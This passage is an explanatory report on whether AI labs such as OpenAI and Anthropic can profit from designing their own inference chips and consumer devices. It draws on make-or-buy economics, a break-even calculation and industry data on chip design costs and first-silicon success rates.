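# Can an AI lab succeed at building its own chips and devices? The evidence from past hardware ventures

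## What building its own hardware means for an AI lab

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are general-purpose AI labs, meaning their main business is training broad AI models and serving them to users. Both grew using other firms' hardware and now want some of their own. OpenAI has a first data-centre chip, Jalapeño, and plans a consumer speaker. Anthropic is hiring a team to design chips. Chips and devices have different customers and can fail in different ways, so a lab could succeed at one and fail at the other.

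### Why a lab needs accelerators

An AI model that generates text is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To produce each fragment of text, a computer does billions of multiplications and additions with these weights. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time. An accelerator is a chip specialised for this arithmetic, with thousands of small units that calculate in parallel. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally used for video games.

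Labs use accelerators for training and inference. In training, thousands of linked chips process text and other data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's weights as they go. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Calculation speed usually limits training, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, while memory more often limits inference, because the chip must read the weights again for every new fragment of text. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. OpenAI designed its own chip for inference alone. Axios noted in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* that the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train new models.

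Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew even faster, about seventeenfold over the two years, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's mix of chips could perform about as many operations per second, on paper, as 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 2025 OpenAI split this capacity roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

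Unlike a chip start-up, a lab that spends on that scale has captive demand, meaning computing work it can assign to its own chip without winning any outside customers. About half of OpenAI's capacity is used for inference, which an inference-only chip could in principle take over.

### Why most accelerators come from Nvidia

Estimates of Nvidia's position depend on what the estimator counts. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the company about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts the figure at about 70%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) has Nvidia supplying about three-fifths of AI computing power. Much of the difference probably comes from chips that are never sold on the open market. When Google designs an accelerator and installs it in its own data centres,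 it adds to the world's computing power but not to accelerator sales. The share of computing power is therefore the better guide to how far a large company can do without Nvidia.

Several advantages protect Nvidia's position. Its long-standing arrangements with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, secure it space on the most advanced production lines. It releases a new design almost every year, so by the time a rival has spent three years matching one generation, Nvidia has released two more. It also sells the networking and cooling that go around the chip. International Business Times calls CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, the de facto standard among AI developers, and code written for CUDA does not run unchanged on other makers' chips. That matters less to a lab than to most buyers, because a lab runs a handful of models at enormous scale and can afford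 engineers to rewrite the code for each one, but the rewriting still takes time.

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. Huxiu puts the price of a top-end Nvidia accelerator at around $30,000. If the company-wide margin held for that chip, it would cost about $7,500 to produce, and the remaining $22,500 or so would cover Nvidia's research, overheads and profit. Labs that consider designing a chip hope to save some of that $22,500. They can't save all of it, because they would have to pay for their own research and suppliers.

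### Degrees of ownership

"Building its own hardware" can mean several things, and companies tend to use the phrase broadly. The options below run from the least vertical integration to the most, where vertical integration means making in-house what a company could buy.

**Renting from a cloud** means that the lab pays for use, while the cloud company buys the chips, puts up the building, finds the electricity and bears the risk that the equipment ages badly. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their computing this way, from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents owned by its competitor xAI, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting also exposes a lab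 to higher prices when supply is short. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% that year.

**Buying merchant chips.** A merchant chip is an accelerator that anyone can buy, such as those made by Nvidia and its nearest GPU rival, AMD. The buyer avoids the cloud provider's mark-up but still pays the chipmaker's, and must also provide the data centre, so the chips are only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, because servers, networking and the rest of the facility also use power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, which would mean owning chips on a larger scale than it had before.

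**Co-designing with a supplier.** Here the lab tells a chipmaker what its models need, for instance how much memory or what kind of links between chips, and the chipmaker works this into a product that the chipmaker owns. The lab gets a better fit and avoids the cost of a failed design. In return it gives up control, since the supplier sets the price and can sell the improved chip to the lab's competitors. (Labs also use "co-design" for something else, the joint design of a model and the chip that runs it, which they can do at this level or the next.)

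**Designing a custom chip.** A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator that a company designs for its own use. The company usually settles the architecture, meaning what the chip computes and how data moves through it. A design partner, which is a chip company, then turns the architecture into something a factory can make, and a foundry, which manufactures other firms' designs, produces it. OpenAI (2026) reports that for Jalapeño it designed the accelerator, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributed boards and racks. The project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory.

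An AI lab that designs its own chips can avoid paying Nvidia's prices, but it has to pay for the design. Google, by Epoch AI's accounting, pays only what partners such as Broadcom charge for its chips. Industry sources cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* put the cost of designing an AI chip at roughly $500 million. If the first chips have a serious fault, the lab needs a respin, a corrected version that the foundry must manufacture afresh. The lab also waits in the same queues as everyone else for HBM and for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

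None of the large AI companies manufactures its own accelerators, and neither does Nvidia. TSMC fabricates chips for all five of the biggest American cloud and internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware. So a lab that "builds its own chip" in practice takes over the design, while an outside company still manufactures it.

A company does not have to take these steps in order. OpenAI has gone straight to designing a chip, Jalapeño, while owning hardly any data-centre hardware, and it plans to install the chip in facilities that Microsoft and other partners run.

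### Who stands where in December 2026

Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that they and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About three-quarters of Google's computing power came from its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* found that every other hyperscaler relied mainly on Nvidia. The table combines these ownership estimates with the chip plans that Axios and The Next Web reported in August 2026.

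| Company | Where its computing power comes from | Its own accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Rents from several clouds, mostly Nvidia chips | Jalapeño, for inference only; a limited number of systems due in 2026, more in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Rents Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips | None yet; confirmed a design team in August 2026 |
| Google | Owns its data centres, mostly TPUs | TPU, for training and inference; also sells it to others |
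| Amazon | Owns its data centres, mostly Nvidia chips | Trainium and Inferentia, in large numbers; also rents them to others |
| Meta | Owns its data centres, mostly Nvidia chips, and rents more | In-house chips in small numbers; a new one, Iris, planned for production from September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Owns its data centres, mostly Nvidia chips | In-house chips in small numbers |

The distinction between custom and merchant chips is becoming less clear at Google, which first designed TPUs for its own use and now offers them to outside customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI has no plan to sell its chip, and Richard Ho, who runs its hardware programme, told Axios that the company's own need for it is too great to imagine selling any.

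Both labs present their own chips as a supplement to those they get from suppliers. Anthropic said that chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD remain central to its growth, ICTbusiness reported. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, lists ten outside partners in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) and describes Jalapeño as one path alongside them. She says OpenAI keeps so many because credible alternatives help it hold prices down as the market shifts. By that reasoning, a custom chip can be worth having even if it does a modest share of the work, provided suppliers believe that share could grow.

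### Why a consumer device is a different undertaking

Friar lists data centres, chips and "AI-native devices" among the layers that OpenAI wants to develop together, but the chip and device businesses have little in common.

A lab that builds its own chip is the chip's only customer. If the chip is slower than expected, engineers can give it easier work, and if a batch is faulty, they can move requests to rented GPUs while they find the cause. ChatGPT users don't need to know which chip produced an answer. To sell a speaker or a phone, however, the lab has to persuade individual consumers who already own devices that do most of the same things.

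Selling devices also involves work that has little in common with selling subscriptions, where a lab can withdraw a bad release overnight. A consumer electronics company normally hires a contract manufacturer, a firm such as Foxconn that assembles products to other companies' designs. It has to order parts and book assembly lines months before the first sale, based on a guess about demand. If the guess is too low, the product sells out at launch. If it is too high, the company takes a write-down, an accounting charge recognizing that the unsold stock is worth less than it cost. Shops take a share of the price, and customers expect repairs, replacements, refunds and phone support. Safety and radio rules also vary by country.

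Unlike an ordinary gadget, an AI device keeps costing the lab money after the sale, because each question the owner asks runs inference in a data centre. If the device has no subscription, the owners who use it most cost the lab the most. This expense is the one link between building chips and building devices, since a cheaper inference chip would make the device cheaper to run.

### What counts as success

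A working chip is an engineering achievement, and a lab can have one without having succeeded at hardware. Four tests matter for a chip:

1. It runs production work. Real users' requests go through it, day after day and in volume. Samples that run a model in a laboratory do not meet this test.
2. It costs less per unit of useful work than buying. The comparison has to cover the chip's design cost, its price from the design partner, the surrounding system and the electricity, all set against the tokens (fragments of text) that come out at a speed users will accept.
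3. Later generations follow. Nvidia's near-yearly designs mean that a single good chip has a short life, and the design team is expensive to keep if it has nothing to do next.
4. It weakens dependence on suppliers. Either the lab shifts a meaningful share of its computing to its own chip, or it gets better terms from the companies it still buys from.

The cost test is the easiest to fudge. The H100 equivalent is based on peak operations per second, a specification-sheet figure, and Epoch AI itself warns that memory and software can make two chips with the same figure perform quite differently. Performance per watt, the useful output divided by the power used, is a better measure, particularly for a company short of electricity, but it leaves out the cost of the chip.

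A lab that moves work from Nvidia's GPUs to a chip that Broadcom implements still depends on a powerful supplier, and it may be waiting for the same foundry and memory makers as before. The lab gains from the switch if Broadcom is cheaper or easier to replace than Nvidia, which depends on the contract.

A device succeeds if people buy it and keep using it after the first few weeks, and if the product line either earns back its cost or serves a stated purpose that is worth the loss. For example, a company might reasonably sell a speaker below cost to bring in subscribers. But it has to state that purpose in advance and show that the subscribers came, because otherwise it could present almost any failed product as strategic by choosing the purpose afterwards.

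## Economic theory: when making a chip beats buying one

A lab that designs its own chip takes over work that it could pay a supplier to do. Economists call this choice the make-or-buy decision and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly in older industries such as cars. Their theories help to show which inputs a company should make, but a lab must do a separate calculation to find how many chips it needs before a design pays for itself.

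### Coase and the cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could in principle trade with one another for every task at market prices. His answer was that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate a contract for each purchase and, in a long contract, commit themselves before they know exactly what they will need. An employer avoids much of this by telling staff what to do. But managing people is also costly, and Coase expected the cost to rise as a company took on more, partly because its managers would make more mistakes. A company therefore grows until organising one more activity itself costs as much as buying it.

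By that rule a lab should probably buy its chips. A few large contracts cover most of what it needs, so negotiating them costs little next to the price of the chips. Coase thought vague long-term contracts were mainly a problem with labour, because a buyer of goods can state the important features in advance, as a lab can with accelerators, which come with specification sheets. The cost of organising the work in-house looks high by comparison. Coase argued that this cost rises as a company's activities become less alike, and designing silicon has little in common with training models. A consumer device, which needs factories, shops and repairs, is even further from a lab's usual work.

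However, Coase set monopoly aside, and Nvidia's pricing power is a large part of why labs want their own chips. In his account, a company takes over a supplier's work only if the extra cost of organising it is less than the cost of dealing through the market. When the supplier also keeps about three-quarters of the price as gross margin, a lab can save money by making its own chips even if it is much less efficient than Nvidia at developing them.

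Shortages strengthen the case for making chips a little. Coase observed that rationing encourages companies to produce for themselves, provided that it doesn't apply to what they make for their own use. That condition only partly holds for an AI lab, because its custom chips need the same scarce production lines and memory as Nvidia's.

### Williamson and hold-up

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson advised companies to buy generic inputs and consider making specialised ones. Specialised inputs can require investments that lose value if they are moved to another use or customer. A buyer may start with many suppliers bidding for its business, but once it has picked one and both have made such investments, neither can easily leave. Contracts can't cover everything, so when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high, one side can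 refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, which economists call hold-up. If a single company owns both stages of production, a manager can settle the dispute.

The textbook example of hold-up is General Motors and Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies. In the mid-1920s Fisher refused to build a body plant near a GM factory in Flint, Michigan, and in 1926 GM took full control of the company. Economists still argue about the case. Coase objected that companies can deal with hold-up through better contracts, without a takeover.

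The premises hold unevenly for a lab that buys from Nvidia. The chips are generic, since any other AI company could use them and a lab can rent them from several clouds. The software is specific, because code tuned for Nvidia's CUDA platform loses value on other chips. But Williamson noted that a buyer can redesign a product to make it less specific, at some loss of performance, and Anthropic does something similar by running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The premise about unforeseen events holds best, because researchers change the design of their models faster than anyone can design a chip. Nvidia's high prices are not hold-up in Williamson's sense, because Nvidia charges them to newcomers as well as to customers with years of CUDA code.

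A custom chip is much more specialised than the chip it replaces. A chip designed around one lab's models is worth little to anyone else, and a lab that falls out with its design partner halfway through can't quickly find another. Under Williamson's rule, the lab should keep control of the specialised part, the architecture, and buy standard parts and manufacturing from outsiders. OpenAI and Broadcom have divided the work roughly this way.

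*Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* disputes Williamson's hypothesis that specialised assets favour common ownership. It shows that high specificity can favour separate companies when the supplier's outside options matter and it makes several kinds of investment. For example, a supplier whose product suits many customers might spend effort on pleasing all of them. If only one buyer can use the product, the supplier has no other customers to please, so that buyer has less reason to own the supplier.

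Williamson also explained why companies shouldn't make everything. A large company that buys a supplier will struggle to let it run as before and intervene only when that helps. The owner controls the accounts and can shift costs onto the unit it bought, the unit's managers may take less care of assets they no longer own, and disputes turn into office politics. A lab's in-house chip team could have the same problem. It has a guaranteed customer, so it faces less pressure than Nvidia, and senior managers may push researchers to use a chip they would never have chosen. A lab can limit the damage by continuing to buy outside chips and comparing them honestly with its own.

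### Christensen and products that are not yet good enough

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argued that the choice between making and buying depends on how well existing products serve customers. In their view, while customers want more performance than anyone can deliver, companies that design the interacting parts together do best, because fixed interfaces between suppliers force compromises. Once products are more than good enough, customers care more about price and convenience, and specialists who make standard parts overtake the integrated companies.

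AI inference is plausibly still in the earlier stage. Friar argues that developing the model, serving software, chip, memory and network together lets OpenAI improve speed, energy use and cost at once. She also argues that cheaper, more capable AI makes more kinds of work worthwhile. If she is right, it will be some time before customers have more performance than they can use.

But Nvidia is integrated too. It has designed its processors, networking and software together for much longer than any lab has. A lab can add only the model, and the value of doing so depends on how closely engineers can fit a chip to a model and whether the next model still suits the chip. Christensen's theory is also easier to apply in hindsight, because it is hard to tell at the time when a product has become good enough.

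### What studies of cars and memory chips found

Williamson reported that researchers had run more than 800 tests of his theory by 2006, with broadly supportive results. In an early test, *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982), Monteverde and Teece used data from the American car industry. They concluded that the know-how engineers build up while developing a part is important in deciding which work a company should do itself, because that knowledge is costly to transfer to another company. For a chip, the lab knows its models best and the design partner knows how to turn an architecture into silicon, so the finding supports splitting the work at least as well as it supports bringing all of it in-house.

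The study also explains what car makers chose to do, but doesn't show whether those choices worked. *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?* (2008), by Sharon Novak and Scott Stern, examines results using data on luxury cars. Outsourced systems tended to perform better when a model was new, while systems made in-house improved more over the model's life. If chips follow that pattern, a lab should expect its first design to disappoint and judge the programme by whether later ones improve.

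*What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012) is the closest study to the chip business. It covers the 36 companies that sold DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, over 12 product generations between 1974 and 2005. Manufacturers print a circuit on silicon by shining light through a mask that carries the pattern. Some companies made their own masks and others bought them. Kapoor and Adner measured how many quarters after the first company each competitor shipped a new generation, and adjusted for the fact that some kinds of company, such as larger ones, were more likely to make masks.

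In 10 of the 12 generations, the company that shipped first made its own masks. In the 2009 draft of the study, mask makers led by an average of 2.5 quarters when a new generation needed only better components, and by 5 quarters when the connections between components changed as well. Those connections changed with the 64-kilobit chip, for example, when manufacturers began to scan light gradually across the silicon instead of exposing it all at once.

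Companies that bought their masks could partly catch up by learning about them. Kapoor and Adner measured this knowledge by counting patents on masks and on resist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the silicon. Buyers with one standard deviation more patents than average lagged by 1 quarter instead of 2.5 in one case, and by 2.7 quarters instead of 5 in another. A lab could therefore gain something by hiring chip engineers even if it never designs a chip, because they would know what to ask suppliers for.

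The speed advantage itself applies less well to AI labs. Kapoor and Adner studied companies that already made memory chips, and left out each company's first generation because they wanted to see how established producers coped with change. Their results therefore don't cover a newcomer such as a lab building its first chip. They also measured time to market, and a company can be early and still lose money.

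### The break-even calculation

The number of chips a lab needs before its own design pays for itself depends on four quantities. F is the fixed cost of one chip generation, including its software. P is the price of a merchant chip, C is what the lab pays for each of its own chips, and r is the performance of the lab's chip relative to the merchant chip on the work the lab wants to do.

If the lab installs N of its own chips, they do the work of r × N merchant chips, which would have cost r × N × P. The lab has spent F + N × C. The two sums are equal when the number of chips is

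N* = F / (r × P − C)

Suppose F is $1 billion, P is $40,000 and C is $20,000. If the lab's chip performs as well as the merchant chip (r = 1), each one saves $20,000 and the lab breaks even at 50,000 chips. At r = 0.8, each one replaces only $32,000 worth of merchant chips, so the saving falls to $12,000 and the lab needs about 83,000 chips to break even. Now suppose the project slips by a year, while merchant chips double in performance at the same price. The lab's chip hasn't changed, but r has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. Each one now replaces $16,000 worth of merchant chips and costs $20,000, so the lab loses another $4,000 on every chip it installs and can never break even.

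Huxiu's published figure of $30,000 can replace the guess for P, and The Next Web's $500 million can replace the guess for F, although a full software effort could raise F considerably. The cost per chip is harder to find. The $7,500 that Nvidia's margin implies is probably the minimum, since a lab orders fewer chips and pays its design partner's profit. The table shows the break-even number at that cost and at two higher ones.

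| Lab's cost per chip | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7,500 | 22,000 | 30,000 | 111,000 |
| $15,000 | 33,000 | 56,000 | never |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 | never |

OpenAI's plans are far larger than any number in the table. RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* reports that the October 2025 agreement covers 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, drew 2 kilowatts, that would be 5 million chips. Even if these were spread over four generations, there would be more than a million of each, and a fixed cost of $1 billion per generation would add less than $1,000 to each chip. With captive demand on that scale, OpenAI can afford the design. It has more reason to worry that r × P is less than C, because then every additional chip would add to the loss.

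That condition gets harder to meet over time. With the original figures, a new chip is worth ordering only while r is above 0.5. If the chip arrives on schedule at r = 0.8 and merchant chips double in performance for the same price every year, r falls to 0.5 after about eight months. After that, the lab should keep running the chips it has already paid for, but it would do better to buy merchant chips unless its next design is ready. A respin can therefore do damage beyond the cost of the corrected version, because the months lost can push r below the threshold.

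Saving electricity lowers the break-even number only modestly. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 2 kilowatts, including the equipment around it, uses about $5,000 of electricity in four years. If the lab's chip used half as much, the break-even number at r = 0.8 would fall from about 83,000 to 74,000. An efficient chip is worth far more to a lab that can't get more power, because it lets the lab serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

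### The gain from a credible threat

The formula treats P as fixed, but a lab with its own chip may be able to negotiate a lower price. Once the lab has paid for the design, it can get the work of one merchant chip for C / r, which is $25,000 in the example with r = 0.8. A supplier that asks $40,000 risks losing the order, while any price below $25,000 would keep it. The lab's threat to switch is weaker before it has designed a chip, because it would still have to pay F.

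The savings can be large even if the lab hardly uses its own chip. A lab that buys 250,000 merchant chips and gets 10% off a $40,000 price saves $1 billion, which is the entire fixed cost in the example. But a lower P also reduces what the lab saves on each chip of its own, which weakens the case for manufacturing the chip in volume. If the lab then cancelled the programme to save money, merchant prices could rise again.

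A lab that builds its own chip can use it to negotiate a lower price only if losing the order would also hurt the supplier. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can sell a departing customer's share to someone else. An inference-only chip such as Jalapeño also gives OpenAI little leverage over the price of training chips.

The evidence that OpenAI's chip has lowered prices is circumstantial. Friar says OpenAI's choice of suppliers has helped hold prices down, but gives no figure for a discount. RTÉ reported that the Broadcom agreement came a week after AMD gave OpenAI an option to buy a stake in AMD as part of a 6-gigawatt supply deal. Days before that, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. An option on a supplier's shares can work like a rebate, and both suppliers could have known about the chip, since Reuters had reported the project the year before.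 But they could also have been competing with each other, and would have had reason to offer such a large customer good terms anyway.

Nvidia's margins show no sign of a price war so far. Its reported gross margin rose from 73.4% in the quarter ending October 2025 to 75.0% in the quarter ending July 2026, and has barely moved since. For the quarter ending January 2027, the company expects 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The expected drop could come from discounts, or from the new Vera Rubin generation that Nvidia has just begun shipping, since new products often cost more to make at first.

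In any case, a discount for OpenAI alone would barely change Nvidia's company-wide margin. Hyperscalers, several of which have their own accelerators, account for $60.1 billion, or just over half, of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. If Nvidia had cut its prices to all of them by 20%, with the same unit sales and costs, its margin would have dropped only from about 75% to 72%.

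## Engineering evidence: how a chip is made and where projects fail

The break-even calculation assumes that the lab's chip works and arrives on schedule. In industry surveys, chip engineers report that few designs work the first time and that most projects run late.

### From workload to tape-out

Engineers begin by measuring the work the chip will do. They record how many calculations each request needs, how often existing accelerators wait for memory and how much data passes between chips. A lab can do this better than a chip company, because it sees all its own traffic and has some idea of what its next models will look like.

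Architects use the measurements to choose the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory and the speed of the links between chips. They simulate many combinations and weigh performance against power, silicon area and time. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, adds that a team now needs to tell suppliers early how many wafers and how much memory and packaging it will want, or it may not get them.

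Next, engineers write the logic in a hardware description language, code that specifies what each part of the circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. In most modern designs, only 20–30% of this code is original. For the rest, such as the circuits that connect a processor to its memory, the company reuses code from earlier chips or licenses it. A lab has no earlier chips to draw on, but a design partner such as Broadcom can contribute its own circuits.

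Verification means checking that the logic does what the architects specified. Engineers simulate the chip, feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. They also use formal verification, in which software proves that a rule holds for every possible input, for instance that ordinary programs can never change a protected setting. Formal tools work poorly on large arithmetic blocks, which make up much of an accelerator, so engineers can't rely on proof alone.

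Simulation is slow, so to run real software before the chip exists, engineers load the design onto an emulator, a machine full of reprogrammable chips that imitate the new one. An emulator runs about 1,000 times faster than simulation but far slower than the finished chip.

When the tests pass, the team freezes the logic. Layout software converts it into transistors, places them on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Before tape-out, the team checks the result against the foundry's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages.

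### From tape-out to volume production

The foundry makes a set of masks from the design and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. When the first samples come back, engineers check whether they start up and give correct results, and how fast and hot they run. Engineers can work around some faults by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Other faults need a respin, in which the design is revised and the chip is made again. A small fix changes only some of the wiring layers, but for a large one the team has to go back through logic, verification and layout, and usually needs a full new set of masks.

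In qualification, engineers typically run chips hot for 72 to 168 hours to weed out those that would fail early. They then test the chips in boards and racks with the software that will run on them. In volume production, the foundry increases output and tries to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

The table's manufacturing times come from Wong and colleagues, and its verification share comes from the 2026 survey by Siemens Verification Academy. Companies seldom publish schedules for the other steps, so those durations are rules of thumb. Many of the steps overlap.

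| Step | Usual duration | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring the workload | 1–3 months | Engineers treat today's models as a forecast of those the chip will run |
| Architecture | 3–6 months | The chip has too little memory, or features added late make it too big |
| Writing the logic | 6–12 months | Engineers misread the specification, or someone changes it late |
| Verification | About half of project time | Nobody tests the rare combination of events that breaks the chip |
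| Physical layout | 3–9 months | Signals arrive too late, and the logic has to change |
| Tape-out and mask-making | A few weeks | A fault comes to light after the foundry has made the masks |
| First samples | 2–4 months to make, then weeks or months of testing | The chip doesn't start, or runs slower or hotter than planned |
| Correction | Several months per respin | The fix exposes another fault |
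| Qualification | Weeks to months | Chips fail under heat, or the boards and drivers don't work together |
| Volume production | Several months to build up | Yield is low, or memory or packaging runs short |

A complex chip whose first samples work may enter production in 9 to 12 months, according to *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* in Tom's Hardware. The start-up Cognichip told SemiWiki that a new chip takes two to three years to go from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to reach production, but Cognichip sells design technology and so has reason to stress the delays.

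### How often chips work first time

The best-known evidence comes from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design and verification software, runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. Siemens benefits when chip companies worry about faults, because its verification tools are used to find them. According to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Wilson Research Group carried out the 2024 survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias.

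The survey counts a chip as a first-silicon success if it goes into production without a respin. The success rate was 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, which quotes a Siemens executive who was presenting the company's verification tools. The rate fell to 5% in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The share of projects running late also rose, from about two-thirds, where it had been for many years, to 75% in 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Most projects were still late in 2026.

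Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 participants, of whom 284 worked on FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, and 320 on the kind of chip a lab would design. The 5% therefore represents about 16 people. The long decline is also less certain. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says the company switched from industry lists to a commercial sample provider in 2024, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Siemens' 2024 report, however, describes a sample drawn from industry lists. The fall from 14% to 5% is firmer evidence, because Siemens says it used the same recruitment method both times.

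The survey's 5% success rate is better evidence that a lab should expect a respin than that its chip won't work, because the other 95% of projects didn't necessarily fail. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Semiconductor Engineering reported, and companies that design chips for their own use often budget for one.

Faults in the logic are the most common cause of respins. In an earlier edition of the survey, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield came next, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Companies' own design errors caused more of the logic faults than the blocks they had bought or reused. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, doesn't think a single cause explains the recent fall. He points out that chips now depend on firmware and many interacting parts, so a chip can fail when it runs real software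 even if each block passed its own tests.

Foster also argues, in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, that the decline is especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including hyperscalers. In his view they lack decades of experience with what goes wrong, underestimate verification, and bring habits from software, where a product can be fixed after release. He gives no separate success rate for these companies, but the description fits an AI lab well.

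Newcomers can succeed, though. Synopsys' *From Concept to Tape-Out* reports that the start-up SiMa.ai got working first samples of its first AI chip with 30 people and an outside design partner. SiMa.ai designed its next chip entirely in-house, took 18 months from first logic to tape-out and again needed no respin. *Using Synopsys Tools, Complex AI SoC Achieves Verification in 5 Weeks* (Benson, 2025) describes a demonstration that the start-up Rebellions gave five weeks after its first samples arrived. Both companies used tools from Synopsys, which publicises its customers' successes, so the two cases show only that a small team can succeed.

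### What a design costs

The most quoted cost estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports their maximum costs as $590 million for a chip on a 3-nanometre process, $416 million at 5 nanometres and $217 million at 7. A smaller nanometre figure means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

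Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* argues that such headline numbers are inflated. IBS estimated the cost of designing a 16- or 14-nanometre chip at about $310 million in 2014, but at $106 million in 2018. Its 5-nanometre estimate has also fallen, from $542 million in 2018. AI accelerators may also be cheaper to design than other large chips, because much of the silicon repeats the same arithmetic unit. Still, the article accepts that the estimates are of the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

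The industry estimate of $500 million for one AI chip may leave out a large part of the cost. Sources told Reuters that the necessary software and surrounding equipment could double a cost of that size (Republic World, 2025). The $1 billion in the break-even example is therefore realistic for a lab that starts from nothing. A successful second generation should cost less because the lab can reuse code.

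A single tape-out costs far less than the whole design. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* puts a set of masks at close to $40 million at 3 nanometres, about 7% of the IBS design estimate. The months lost to a respin usually matter more than the cost of the masks. With merchant chips doubling in performance every year, a six-month respin would cut the lab's saving in the earlier example from $12,000 to about $2,600 per chip, a loss of more than $900 million over 100,000 chips.

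### Why software decides many cases

Software determines how close a chip gets to its peak speed. Researchers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which uses small programs called kernels for the core arithmetic. A compiler translates the rest of the model into instructions and assigns each piece of data a place in memory. If a kernel loads data even slightly too late, thousands of arithmetic units sit idle.

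Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, includes compilers, kernels, debugging tools and libraries, and outside developers have been writing and correcting code for it since. A rival has to reproduce much of that work before its hardware is useful to customers. AMD's MI300X, for example, had about a third more peak speed than Nvidia's H100 and more than twice the memory. But when SemiAnalysis tested both chips in December 2024, the MI300X, running AMD's publicly released software, trained models more slowly than the H100 in most comparisons, and the testers needed help from AMD's engineers to get around bugs. AMD has improved its software since then.

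Software is also the largest item in the budget. IBS estimates that designing a large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

A company that sells chips has to support models it has never seen, written by thousands of customers who may leave if their code runs badly. A lab that writes its own serving code needs fast kernels for the few dozen operations its models use. If the chip is for inference only, the lab can skip training software. It doesn't have to write manuals for outsiders or keep old programs working, and when a kernel is slow, the engineers who wrote the model can change the model instead.

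The lab still has to write a compiler, drivers, firmware and the code that spreads a model across many chips, and maintain all of it alongside the code for the GPUs it keeps. It can start this work on an emulator before the chip is made. The start-up Etched had 40 software developers working on an emulated version of its chip, according to Synopsys' *A Bumblebee Moment for AI Silicon*. Emulation also reduces the risk of finding out only after manufacture that a chip runs current models badly.

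### Models change faster than chips

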